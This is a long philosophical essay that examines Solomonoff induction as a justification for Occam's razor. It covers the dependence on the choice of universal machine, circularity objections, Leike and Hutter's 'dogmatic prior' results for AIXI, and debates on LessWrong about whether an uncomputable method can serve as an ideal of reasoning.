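One commenter pointed out that the Norse already knew about human beings, so their picture of the world had to include angry agents anyway. Another argued that the Norse would have done badly judging ideas by the length of Turing-machine programs. Their own language was a better guide because its short words reflected what mattered in their surroundings. Animals caused many of the things they saw, so a giant animal moving underground was a reasonable guess about earthquakes, however long a program for an animal might be. On this view, English is a good choice of language, and the reason to reject the thunder god is that investigation counts against him, not that he is complex.

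The objection holds against the argument as Yudkowsky put it. He counts the full complexity of a mind against the Thor hypothesis, which is right only if lightning is the only thing to explain. A program that accounts for everything the Norse had seen must already produce people, and it can reuse whatever produces them for Thor. When a vase falls over at home, nobody blames the wind rather than a person on the grounds that brains are complicated. Defenders of the post have replied that people follow from the laws of physics, while Thor would have to be part of those laws. But in Norse myth Thor has parents, so a believer could treat him as one more inhabitant of the world, with unusual powers.

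Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's comparison depends heavily on the word "emotional". If intelligence has a simple mathematical core, a program for an intelligent god without human feelings might be quite short. AIXItl gives this some support, since its program would be short even though running it is infeasible. One reply was that the god's program would need to specify a mind that wants electricity to behave exactly as Maxwell's equations require.

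That reply is better than the original argument because it doesn't require knowing how long a program for a brain is. A Thor program that matched every electrical measurement would have to contain Maxwell's equations or something equivalent. One could then shorten it by deleting Thor and keeping the equations, just as one could shorten the message by deleting the witch and keeping the pattern. But the reply depends on having measurements to match. For someone who has only watched storms, the equations predict little that "Thor gets angry in bad weather" does not, and they might never save enough bits to make up for their length. The commenter who said that Thor fails on the evidence was largely right, although the evidence counts against Thor by making the equations worth including despite their length.

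*Is the human brain a valid choice for the Universal Turing Machine in Solomonoff Induction?* (2018), a question on LessWrong, takes the case for English to its extreme. The questioner imagines a universal machine consisting of a simulated person in an empty room with an endless notebook, who reads instructions in English and writes out predictions. The witch sentence is very short on this machine. One respondent answered that the instructions would still have to describe what the witch did and how it led to the data. They also thought that a brain, which already contains what a person has learned, is more like the result of updating on evidence than a starting point. Another said that anyone who builds favorite hypotheses into a machine will get those hypotheses back, and that this results from the choice of machine, not from Solomonoff induction.

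These answers deal with the witch, who predicts nothing on any machine, but they don't show that Thor is complex. On the human machine, "anger" takes one word. Maxwell's equations take a program only a little longer than on an ordinary computer, because the instructions can include an ordinary program for the person to work through by hand. Program lengths on the two machines can differ by as much as the length of a translator between them, which here would have to include a program that simulates a person. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so a translator that spelled it out would need about six billion bits for that alone. A difference that large could easily reverse which of Thor and Maxwell's equations counts as simpler.

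Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, thinks the choice of language is the main philosophical problem for priors of this kind. In a language where only fairies have short descriptions, fairies would start out overwhelmingly probable. Scientists in a settled field can use the field's own language, but a revolutionary theory is often clumsy to state in the old terms, and part of its purpose is to create a language in which the world looks simpler. The right language also can't be the one that matches nature's real divisions, since finding those divisions is one of the main purposes of inquiry. Pruss therefore recommends a language suited to people as communicators, and defends this partly by trust in human nature and partly by belief in a good God. Yudkowsky, by contrast, measured simplicity by program length to avoid depending on what people find easy to say.

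### How far anyone can compare real theories

A program that predicts lightning from Maxwell's equations would also have to specify how finely to divide space and time, the values of the constants (about 33 bits for ten decimal digits), and the distribution of charge in the cloud. The details of the cloud could easily take more bits than the equations. A full comparison would count all of this, plus any features of the lightning the program failed to predict. The same count can't be made for Thor, because nobody has specified in numbers what he would do.

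Writing a program for a theory shows that the shortest one is at most that long, but no general method can show that a shorter one doesn't exist. A modest simulation is therefore good evidence that Maxwell's equations are simple. The claim that Thor is complex needs evidence that no short program exists, and the length of every known description of a mind doesn't provide it. If physics is simple and brains arise from it, the shortest program for a particular brain might consist of the laws, the starting conditions and directions for finding that brain in the output. Yudkowsky's "enormously easier" is a programmer's sensible judgment about programs people know how to write, rather than a measurement.

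Comparisons of program length are much safer when one hypothesis is another with something added, as when someone adds a witch to a description of a pattern. The shared part cancels, so the only question is whether the addition predicts anything. Such comparisons also work in statistics, where researchers can choose a limited set of models and a code for them before looking at the data. Wallace and Dowe point to many successes with this approach on problems for which conventional statistics had no general method.

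## Whether Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor

Even if program length measures simplicity, one can still ask why short programs should be more likely to be true. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook suggests that mathematics has the answer. It describes a common belief that whatever compresses past data best also predicts best, and offers what it presents as the first rigorous proof. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) noted that many writers hint at such a justification of the razor but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written it out in detail. He did so before attacking it. He says the justification must give a reason to prefer simplicity without assuming that the world is simple.

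### The premises and the objections to them

1. *Some computable process, possibly involving chance, generates the data.* Nobody knows this. In *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a LessWrong dialogue, a character called Alice suggests that the universe might be more powerful than a Turing machine, or might run on a machine with odd habits, such as printing a huge run of ones after most zeros. Her friend Bob starts to answer that the simplest model is the likeliest, then notices that he is using the razor to defend the razor. A commenter has a better reply. Dominance holds on every string, whatever produced it, so someone who only wants to match other predictors can drop the premise and assume that the other predictors are computable.

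2. *On such data, the Solomonoff mixture predicts almost as well as the best computable predictor, and its probabilities converge to the true ones.* "Almost" covers a constant that may be larger than the amount of data. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who accepts a predictor that no computer can run must accept rivals of equal power too. Putnam's construction then produces a sequence that the mixture never learns and some rival does. The same happens at every level of the standard hierarchy of ever more powerful idealized computers, so Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction exists. A defender can answer that nobody will ever meet a rival of that kind.

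3. *The mixture favors short programs.* It does, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. The commenter who made the point about dominance also notes that a prior that gave some long programs more weight than some short ones would have the same good properties. The usual reply is that every prior over infinitely many programs has to favor short ones eventually.

The argument is meant to show that favoring short programs leads to accurate predictions. The premises about computability and dominance support a weaker conclusion, that the mixture predicts about as well as any computer could after an initial loss of unknown size. But only the last premise is about simplicity, so the case for Occam's razor depends on whether the objection to that premise can be answered.

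### What counting proves

The probabilities of competing hypotheses add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Every hypothesis longer than the longest of these has a probability below 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any other positive probability, so for any hypothesis with a positive probability, all but finitely many of the longer ones are less probable. If there are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, their average probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ, because their probabilities also add up to at most 1. Neither result depends on an assumption about the world.

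The counting argument also settles almost nothing about any particular pair of programs. In the earlier example with the data 010101, the program that alternates forever had 10 bits and the one that switches to ones after six bits had 12. Someone could swap their weights, making the switching program start out four times as probable as the other, without changing the total, and could do the same with infinitely many pairs. The longest program with a probability above 1/1,000 might have a billion bits, and then the argument would give no reason to prefer the simpler of any two theories that people have ever written down. One commenter on the dialogue compares the known laws of physics with the same laws plus a 10% rise in the gravitational constant tomorrow. The counting argument allows a prior that makes the second more probable.

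The argument works for any ranking in which only finitely many hypotheses come before each one, not just a ranking by length. It therefore also works for length as measured on one of Neth's "gruesome" machines, where the odd hypotheses have the short programs.

Another commenter asks what would happen if the universe were finite and could never run a program longer than some fixed number of bits. There would then be finitely many hypotheses, and a prior could give the longest ones the most weight while Solomonoff's method of prediction kept its guarantee. The commenter finds it absurd that a principle for thinking well here and now should depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scale. Someone else is willing to accept this and say the razor doesn't apply in a finite universe. That answer is consistent, but it means the razor could no longer serve as general advice.

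A more ambitious version of the counting argument gives equal weight to all strings of the same length. Among all strings of 20 bits, 1,024 begin with a given 10-bit program and 256 begin with a given 12-bit program. If the machine ignores whatever follows a complete program, the shorter one has four times as many copies, the same ratio as in the Solomonoff prior. Critics in the same discussion replied that real compilers usually reject a program with junk at the end, and that nobody writes programs by tossing coins. The calculation is correct, but it replaces the assumption that short programs are more likely with the assumption that the world's program was chosen at random, bit by bit, for a machine that accepts padding.

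### Programs and statements

In the 2010 LessWrong post "The prior of a hypothesis does not depend on its complexity", cousin_it accepts the Solomonoff prior over programs but denies that it makes simple *statements* more probable than complicated ones. "A and B and C and D" is about as complex as "A or B or C or D", but the first can never be more probable than the second. A short statement can also have a prior probability close to zero. An example is "the true theory of everything is the alphabetically first program of complexity N", where N is a gigantic number with a short name.

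A program specifies everything about the data, while an ordinary statement leaves most things open. A vast number of programs describe worlds in which "This patient has cancer" is true, and the statement's probability is the total weight of those programs. In the three-program example, "A or B" takes longer to say than "A" but has a higher starting weight, 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹² instead of 2⁻¹⁰.

So the post is correct and consistent with the formalism, but it undercuts the common habit of calling a claim improbable because it takes many words to state. When one statement is another with something added, probability theory alone makes the longer one no more probable. For example, "the sequence alternates and a witch made it" cannot be likelier than "the sequence alternates". Occam's razor is needed only for hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "no witch was involved" and "a witch was involved",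 and sentence length is a poor guide to which of those is more probable.

### The charge of circularity

Sterkenburg's main objection concerns how the premises fit together. He uses a theorem about the two constructions described earlier. One feeds coin tosses to a universal machine, which favors short programs, and the other mixes hypotheses by weight. If the mixture gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer can at least approximate, the two constructions produce exactly the same predictors.

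For this predictor, favoring short programs is therefore the same thing as assuming that a computer could approximate the source of the data. With that substitution, the argument becomes that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable when the source is computable. Any Bayesian mixture is reliable in this sense. A mixture of only A, B and C converges to the truth if one of them is true, and nobody would take that as evidence for whatever A, B and C have in common. A version of the argument that is about matching rival predictors, rather than finding the truth, has the same defect, because it amounts to the claim that a predictor which pools a set of predictors does about as well as any of them.

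Sterkenburg considers a reply he takes from the statistician Sandy Zabell. The premises of every mathematical proof already contain its conclusion, but proofs are useful because they can turn one assumption into another that people find easier to accept. The argument might therefore still help justify Occam's razor if short programs were simple in some natural sense, because the proof would then connect two different ideas.

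He doubts that they are, partly because the lengths depend on the machine. Even if everyone agreed on a small group of natural machines, he says, a defender would still need a new theorem showing that predictors built on those machines do better than the rest. Without that theorem, simplicity would not be what makes these predictors reliable.

The weights cause a similar problem. Hutter argued that the standard weights of 2^(−K) are the best possible, since no other permitted weights improve the guarantee for any hypothesis by more than a constant factor in its weight. But Sterkenburg proves that every mixture of this type can be written both with weights that have this property and with weights that lack it. The predictions are identical, so the optimality depends only on how the formula is written.

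The charge refutes the claim that mathematics shows short programs to be more likely. The guarantee still has some value, because it assumes only that the source is computable. That is a much weaker assumption than simplicity, since a source that needs a trillion-bit program is also computable.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives one reason to trust a short rule that fits the data. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that any bad one would fit by luck. For example, there are about 2.1 million rules of 20 bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 0.9²⁰⁰ chance of fitting 200 independent examples perfectly, which is below one in a billion. So the chance that *any* of the 2.1 million rules is that bad and still fits is at most about 0.15%. With rules of up to 40 bits, there are so many that the same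 calculation gives no guarantee.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a later article in which Sterkenburg defends a justification from this field as an honest one that doesn't assume the best hypothesis is simple. The 2025 paper itself finds the razor's wider relevance to decisions obscure. The calculation above also doesn't show that the truth is probably simple, because it would work for any 2.1 million rules listed before seeing the data, however long they were. It gives a reason not to search through too many hypotheses, provided that future examples come from the same source as the past ones.

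### When the machine is badly chosen

Changing the universal machine changes Solomonoff induction's guarantee on prediction error only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, which chooses actions as well as predicting, has no similar limit on how much the choice of machine matters.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable rule of behavior, such as always doing nothing. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The environment gets a large weight because it has a short program on a suitably chosen universal machine.

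Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hell environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The expected reward from breaking the rule is then at most 1/11 of the maximum, because the hell environment has 10/11 of the total weight and gives no reward once the rule is broken. AIXI therefore obeys as long as its expected reward from obeying is more than a tenth of the maximum. Experience can't change the relative weights while AIXI follows the rule, since both hypotheses predict the same observations.

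To measure how much a bad prior can impair AIXI, Leike and Hutter use Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them, so some versions of AIXI are almost as unintelligent as the measure allows. The scores also depend on which universal machine defines the measure, and some choices can give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum.

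Rathmanner and Hutter propose that a machine is natural if it has a short translator on an agreed reference machine, but this test might not exclude these cases. In the example, ordinary programs need only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. Translating the other way requires descriptions of the reference machine, the rule and the threshold, which can all be short if the rule is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter think such machines should count as unnatural, but know of no definition that achieves this. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines simulate them, which failed because it would have given each machine a stable long-run probability, and no such probabilities exist.

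Little of this carries over to pure prediction. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so false hypotheses keep being tested and lose weight. AIXI never learns what would have happened if it had disobeyed, and Leike and Hutter trace the failure to this lack of exploration. Rewarding AIXI for correct predictions doesn't help if its objective also includes later rewards, because a dogmatic prior can keep it following a rule that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. If its objective includes only the next reward, the threat of hell has no effect and it predicts well.

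The weakness in short runs does carry over. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits on the chosen machine, nothing guarantees fewer than m mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. They propose putting background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the string is never short. This helps if the machine was chosen beforehand without regard to the question, but not if it has a rise in the gravitational constant tomorrow built in, because such a machine can account for the whole scientific record as well as an ordinary one.

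### Convergence and approximation

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually excuse its dependence on the choice of universal machine by saying that the different priors come to agree as data accumulate. They excuse its uncomputability by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth grants each reply on its own but argues that nobody can rely on both.

The reply about agreement uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors assign probability zero to the same events, each assigns probability one to their predictions converging as both are updated on the same data. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because each dominates the other. The reply about approximation cites methods such as a time-limited search for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) also says that computable functions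 can approximate the prior better and better.

But an approximation that someone can use is itself a computable prior. Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that at least one of the priors then gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

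A small example, adapted from one of Neth's, shows how this can happen. One prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The other gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to an endless string of zeros. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is also zero is 50% under the first prior and 99.95% under the second. If the zeros continue, the probability that they will never end stays at 0 under the first prior and approaches 1 under the second.

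One could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences. Neth answers that this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, whereas Solomonoff induction was attractive because it assumed nothing beyond computability. Someone could also say that their real beliefs follow the exact Solomonoff prior and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical person or machine can have an uncomputable prior.

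The logic is sound, and searching longer as the data grow doesn't avoid the problem, because an approximation that does so on a fixed schedule is still a computable predictor. The problem may matter little in practice, though. If two approximations on different machines each give weight to every program within similar, generous limits on running time, both will learn any sequence that such a program generates. Any permanent disagreement between them would then concern patterns that take longer to compute. A more serious problem for the razor, which Neth mentions and sets aside, is that long-run convergence, even where it holds, gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

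### The claim that induction is solved

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the dependence on the machine and the uncomputability as drawbacks. They still conclude that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning, in the same or a similar sense as classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning.

Part of their case is that the method succeeds where older formal systems failed. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If someone has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, this rule gives a 99.9% probability that the next one will be black. But it gives only about a 0.1% probability that the next million will all be black, and zero probability that every raven in an endless series will be. Solomonoff induction gives the program "always black" a positive weight from the start, so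 the probability of a general law can rise close to 1 as evidence accumulates.

One odd result of Solomonoff induction is that the probability that a long run of black ravens ends at the next bird depends on how short a program can specify the number seen so far. An exception is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ravens than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 can be specified by a shorter program. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that both probabilities are tiny and that people rarely know the exact count. One critic on LessWrong thought it clearly insane for an agent's fear of a sudden catastrophe to peak at times that depend on the details of the universal machine it uses.

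The comparison with logic also supports less than it seems to. In Rathmanner and Hutter's own table of parallels, Bayes' rule corresponds to a rule of deduction, and the prior corresponds to the axioms someone adds to logic to reason about a subject. Logic doesn't determine which of those axioms are true. Likewise, a theory of induction could be complete as a method and still not justify the choice of prior.

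Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the world is clearly full of structure, and that Solomonoff induction assumes only that some structure exists. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible set of data. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind this average absurd, because nobody who has seen many black ravens thinks the next is as likely to be white or red as black. But the evidence for structure comes from the past, and David Hume questioned in the 18th century whether we can justify using the past to predict the future. Rathmanner and Hutter explain his objection and admit that it is circular to trust induction because it has worked so far. Solomonoff induction is a precise method that does very well if the world is computable, but they rely on past experience to argue that the world will stay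 orderly.

### Yudkowsky's reflective defense

In "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom", a 2008 essay on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his justification for Occam's razor is circular. He asked why anyone should trust the razor, and answered that he would check how well it has worked, what mathematical arguments support it, and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. He didn't claim that it is self-evident. He would have to do the checking with his present mind, which already uses the razor, because he has no other. He thought this differed from ordinary circular argument because nothing in the loop is exempt from criticism.

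The checking can produce unwelcome results. The LessWrong dialogue quotes a 1999 review by the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who examined the claim that if two models fit their training data equally well, the simpler one is likely to do better on new data. Domingos judged the claim false if taken literally, and found the arguments and evidence for it inadequate. A believer in the razor who follows Yudkowsky's advice would have to consider Domingos's review and perhaps accept a narrower version of the razor.

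Yudkowsky himself raised the problem of minds that reverse Occam's razor and induction. They think complicated theories are more likely than simple ones, and that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When told that their principles have always failed, they answer that this is why the principles should work next time.

Such a rule is consistent. One example reverses Laplace's formula, so that the probability of another success is (failures + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sunrises, Laplace's rule gives another a probability of 11/12, and the reversed rule gives it 1/12. Under the logarithmic scoring used earlier, Laplace's rule has lost about 3.5 bits over those ten days and the reversed rule about 25. But someone who uses the reversed rule to judge its own record will conclude that ten days of bad predictions make a good one more likely. The counting argument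 rules out a prior that favors longer programs without limit, but it allows one that favors them up to a billion bits.

Yudkowsky answered that the aim is to succeed, not just to agree with oneself. This answer gives people who already count failures against a method a good reason to reject the reversed rule. He denied that any argument could persuade every possible mind, and he didn't think anyone could offer a better answer.

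His defense has more trouble with a rival that has never failed. Suppose someone uses a Solomonoff prior on a machine for which "the laws of physics, with stronger gravity from tomorrow" is a shorter program than the unchanged laws, which need an extra instruction. Up to today, this prior could have predicted everything about as well as an ordinary Solomonoff prior. The same theorems apply to it, and its forecast is simple by its own measure. Its user could answer all of Yudkowsky's questions honestly and be satisfied. An ordinary reasoner would object that the date looks arbitrary, but that judgment relies on the ordinary measure of simplicity. If gravity doesn't change, the rival prior will lose a limited number of bits and then correct itself, but nothing in the reflective defense gives its user a reason to correct it today.

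## What it means to call an uncomputable method the standard of reasoning

Someone who accepts a Solomonoff prior still can't calculate with it, so it isn't obvious what the method is a standard for. Its advocates have made at least four different claims:

1. People and machines should do what the method does, as nearly as they can afford to.
2. The method is a benchmark for ranking other methods.
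3. Other methods work because they resemble it.
4. It proves that "reason well from data" is a well-posed problem, with an exact statement and a solution.

One of these can be true without the others. The Carnot engine, for example, is a good benchmark because it sets the limit on how efficient any heat engine can be, but it is a bad design because an engine that reached that limit would run infinitely slowly and deliver no power.

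### A recipe to approximate

*An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (Muehlhauser and Altair, 2012) calls the method the closest thing anyone has found to a "recipe for finding truth". Muehlhauser and Altair admit that nobody has time to follow it, and compare it to a cake recipe that tells you to count out half a cup of water one molecule at a time. You would never finish counting the 4 × 10²⁴ or so molecules, but a measuring cup gives you nearly the same amount of water and a good cake. They argue that once we know the exact recipe for truth, we can look for similar shortcuts.

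Comparing an approximation of Solomonoff induction to a baker who uses a measuring cup instead of counting molecules is too generous. The baker knows roughly how far off the cup can be, but nobody can know how far an approximation is from exact Solomonoff induction. Counting molecules would also end eventually. Muehlhauser and Altair define an algorithm as a procedure that produces its output after a finite series of steps, so exact Solomonoff induction isn't an algorithm by their definition.

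Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gives a more definite way to approximate his method: use the available time to search for a set of programs with as much total weight as possible, then predict with those. This is sensible, but finding more weight doesn't always improve the prediction. In the earlier example with three programs, if the search has found only the fair coin, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 50%. If it then finds the program that switches to ones, the total weight triples, but the probability drops to 17%. The probability reaches the full mixture's 77% only when the search also finds the alternating program.

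Yudkowsky thought approximating Solomonoff induction was a dead end for building an AI. Much of the difficulty of intelligence is in computing things efficiently, and he didn't expect a search through programs to discover efficient ways to reason. Hutter, however, predicted in his 2005 book that algorithms approximating program length or Solomonoff's prior would solve the overwhelming majority of practical learning problems. He counted neural networks with a complexity penalty among these approximations. Such networks don't search through programs one by one, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

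### A benchmark for other methods

In "The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability" (1997), Solomonoff called his method a kind of "Gold Standard" for systems of induction. He said we can never tell how close a computable method comes to the standard, but we can often tell how much closer one method is than another.

Solomonoff scored each method by adding the length of its program to the number of bits needed to encode the data with it, the same total that minimum message length tries to minimize. His example is text compression. A million characters of English, at eight bits each, take up 8 million bits. A common prediction method compresses English to about a third of its original size, and the most refined methods can reach a sixth on very large texts. At those rates the scores would be about 2.7 million and 1.3 million bits. The second method is clearly better, although nobody knows how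 far below 1.3 million the best possible score is.

Small differences in score are less reliable, because the score depends on the shortest program found so far and on the choice of universal machine. Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on the machine a serious flaw, but had come to see it as desirable because it lets a statistician include prior knowledge through the choice of machine. He wrote in the abstract of a 2003 report that good prediction usually requires a different universal distribution for each field.

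Muehlhauser and Altair hoped for a prior that everyone could agree was correct in every situation, which a benchmark that experts adjust to their own field can't provide. They wanted such a prior partly so that people could no longer choose priors that helped them "prove" what they already believed.

Yudkowsky took up this problem in *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue*, written in 2015 and published in full on LessWrong in 2021. Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of the method, questions Blaine, who is devoted to it. She mentions a crackpot website that started from a 10% probability that Canada was planning to invade the United States, and asks whether Solomonoff induction would show that this number is a mathematical error. Blaine says the method determines the probability, given a universal machine and everything Ashley has ever seen and heard, but provides no firm recipe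 for approximating it. Ashley points out that the crackpot could choose a machine on which the invasion is a simple hypothesis. Blaine replies that a good theory of reasoning can make such mistakes obvious, though not impossible.

His example is someone who insists that each new bit has a 99% chance of being a 1, when about half the bits are zeros. Suppose that on this person's machine, the program for a fair coin is 200 bits longer than the program for the delusion. Each pair of bits, a 1 and a 0, favors the coin by a factor of about 25, so the coin becomes the more probable hypothesis after about 86 bits. At 60 bits per second, that takes less than a second and a half. Even if the coin's program were two billion bits longer, it would take only about five and a half months. To keep the delusion after that, the person would have to switch to an even more absurd machine, which would mean changing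 the prior after seeing the data, and that breaks the rules of probability.

This is a good answer to someone whose predictions keep failing, but it doesn't work against a machine that favors a hypothesis on which gravity becomes stronger tomorrow, because the data haven't contradicted that prediction yet.

Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry calls the method a kind of rational ideal because it dominates computable predictors. In the dialogue, Blaine applies this to a simulation of the mathematician Terence Tao, which might take a petabyte to specify. He expects the method to catch up with Tao after losing far fewer bits than that, though the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee it, because some much shorter program might simulate a whole civilization of better predictors.

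### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

In "From Philosophy to Math to Engineering" (2013), Muehlhauser described how ideas often begin as informal reflection, then become exact mathematical idealizations, and finally working technology. Solomonoff induction is at the mathematical stage. Blaine mainly argues that this stage matters even if the technology is decades away, and he uses chess as his example.

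In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a human operator was hiding inside, but he argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply isn't fixed.

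In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine with enough computing power could play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. Beating the world champion in a match took new ideas as well as faster hardware, and no computer did it until 1997. But Shannon, unlike Poe, already understood what kind of work a chess program had to do. Blaine thinks people who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are still confused about the problem. He presents Solomonoff as having done for reasoning what Shannon did for chess.

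*Unbounded analysis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, recommends this approach for making AI safe because nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer. It treats AIXI as a turning point, since its complete definition let people show exactly how a powerful agent's goals could differ from those of its makers. Yudkowsky had used AIXI this way in his 2003 argument with Goertzel.

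The entry also warns that the approach can go wrong, and that one sign of this is a paper that was too easy to write. Someone might write a formal paper about "the ideal goodness of a chess move", use a Greek letter for it, and never say how to calculate it. Trying to write the program would expose the gap. A subtler mistake is to assume away the difficult part. For example, an AI could easily check that a successor it plans to build will share its goals if it could simulate the successor exactly. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, and the problem was to explain how it could trust one at least as capable as itself.

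Critics on LessWrong have made a similar complaint about AIXI. One said he could just as well write a formal program to resurrect everyone who had ever died by looping through every possible brain. Another commented that AIXI had shown that all the complexity of general intelligence lies in the practicalities, because the theory without them is so simple.

The resurrection program can list every brain but has no way to identify the ones that belonged to the dead. Solomonoff induction has an exact rule for judging each program on its list, so it does specify a problem and a solution. But it also assumes away a large part of what people find hard about reasoning, which is coming up with good hypotheses.

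### Whether chess is a fair comparison

A commenter on the 2021 repost found the comparison with chess "a bit fishy". Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so his perfect player needs an absurd but finite amount of computation, while Solomonoff induction needs an infinite amount. Shannon also described a practical version that looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting position, for instance by counting pieces. Even a machine made of gears could have played this way, badly but better than some beginners, which would have been enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that machines can reason can still object that no possible technology could run Solomonoff's method.

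Limiting the method to a finite size helps less than it does in chess. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. Running each as a program for 100 steps would take about four million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. In the dialogue, Blaine himself says the method is harder to approximate than chess.

One reply was that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences is a small Solomonoff inductor and is useful. People can look up the start of a sequence in this database and find known rules that continue it. But mathematicians found those rules, so the database's usefulness is little evidence of how well searching through programs would work.

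A better reply, which came out of a discussion of sorting, is that Solomonoff induction could define good prediction without suggesting how to achieve it. Similarly, a computer could sort a list by trying every possible order until it found one in which each item was at least as large as the one before. This is extremely wasteful, and practical sorting programs don't work this way, but it still shows that whoever wrote the program knows what a sorted list is.

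The commenter who raised the objection accepted a weaker role for the method, as something a computer could approach by running more and more programs for longer. Giving less weight to long-running programs would make it possible to calculate limits on the error, but the result would no longer be Solomonoff induction. The commenter also noted that in a world with a computer powerful enough to run the exact method, the explanations worth considering might also need infinite computation, and the method leaves those out.

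The chess comparison therefore supports the claim that Solomonoff stated the problem of prediction exactly, but it gives little reason to expect his solution to lead to practical methods the way Shannon's led to chess programs.

### Simulating and thinking

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Against Strong Bayesianism" that an ideal Bayesian reasoner simulates every logically possible universe, which isn't thinking in any reasonable sense of the word. With infinite computing power, the simulation may give the same answers as thinking, but Ngo saw no reason to expect that studying one would teach us much about the other.

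Ashley makes nearly the same point in the dialogue. When she suggests that human reasoning involves something the method lacks, Blaine answers that the mixture contains a copy of her that is thinking whatever she is thinking now. She replies that natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. If all good reasoning happens inside the programs the method promotes, the method may be a way to find good reasoners rather than a description of good reasoning.

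Blaine agrees that the method "bootstraps to good epistemology" rather than containing all of it. He says it lacks, for example, the distinction between logical truths and statements about the world. Ashley adds that she understands other people partly by using her own mind as a model, which the method has no explicit way to do. Blaine still considers it the best formal theory of reasoning available. Ashley doesn't want to discard it, but she does want to find out what a better theory would include.

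After reading this exchange, Ngo decided that his position was closer to Yudkowsky's than he had thought. Their remaining disagreement was about whether research should look for a better formal ideal or study how intelligence works in practice. The dialogue moved Ngo slightly towards the first, but he still preferred the second.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked what program you should run on an unimaginably large but finite computer. The commenter answered that you would still want to sample hypotheses instead of listing them all, and to skip the parts of a simulation that don't affect the prediction, so the program would not be a cut-down Solomonoff induction. Such tricks look much more like intelligence than running every program does. Even if two methods approach the same answer as computing power grows without limit, one can be far better than the other on every computer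 that anyone could build.

Someone replied that this was false for a large enough computer. If the computer could perform as many operations as Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits, plain enumeration would include our physical universe among its hypotheses and would do practically as well as the exact method.

The objection and the reply can both be right because they apply to different amounts of computing power. The reply concerns computers so large that efficiency hardly matters. On a computer that fits inside the universe, efficiency matters a great deal, and a more efficient method can beat one that copies the ideal more faithfully. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for calling approximation a dead end. This undermines the claim that the ideal is a recipe, but it can still serve as a benchmark for ranking efficient methods that don't resemble it.

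### Prediction and truth

Muehlhauser and Altair say their ideal machine would not only predict well but also take in observations and output the rule that created them, which they describe as the explanation or the causes. Solomonoff, by contrast, wrote in a 1997 abstract reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that the only argument that need be considered for his techniques is how well they estimate the probabilities of future events. He considered whether they agree with our intuitions about induction a peripheral issue.

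The mathematics supports Solomonoff's more modest claim. Suppose that two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 12, print the same endless sequence but calculate it in different ways. No amount of data can distinguish them, so the shorter program will always have four times the weight of the longer. This doesn't harm the predictions, but someone who wants to know which process is producing the data has only the two-bit difference in length to go on.

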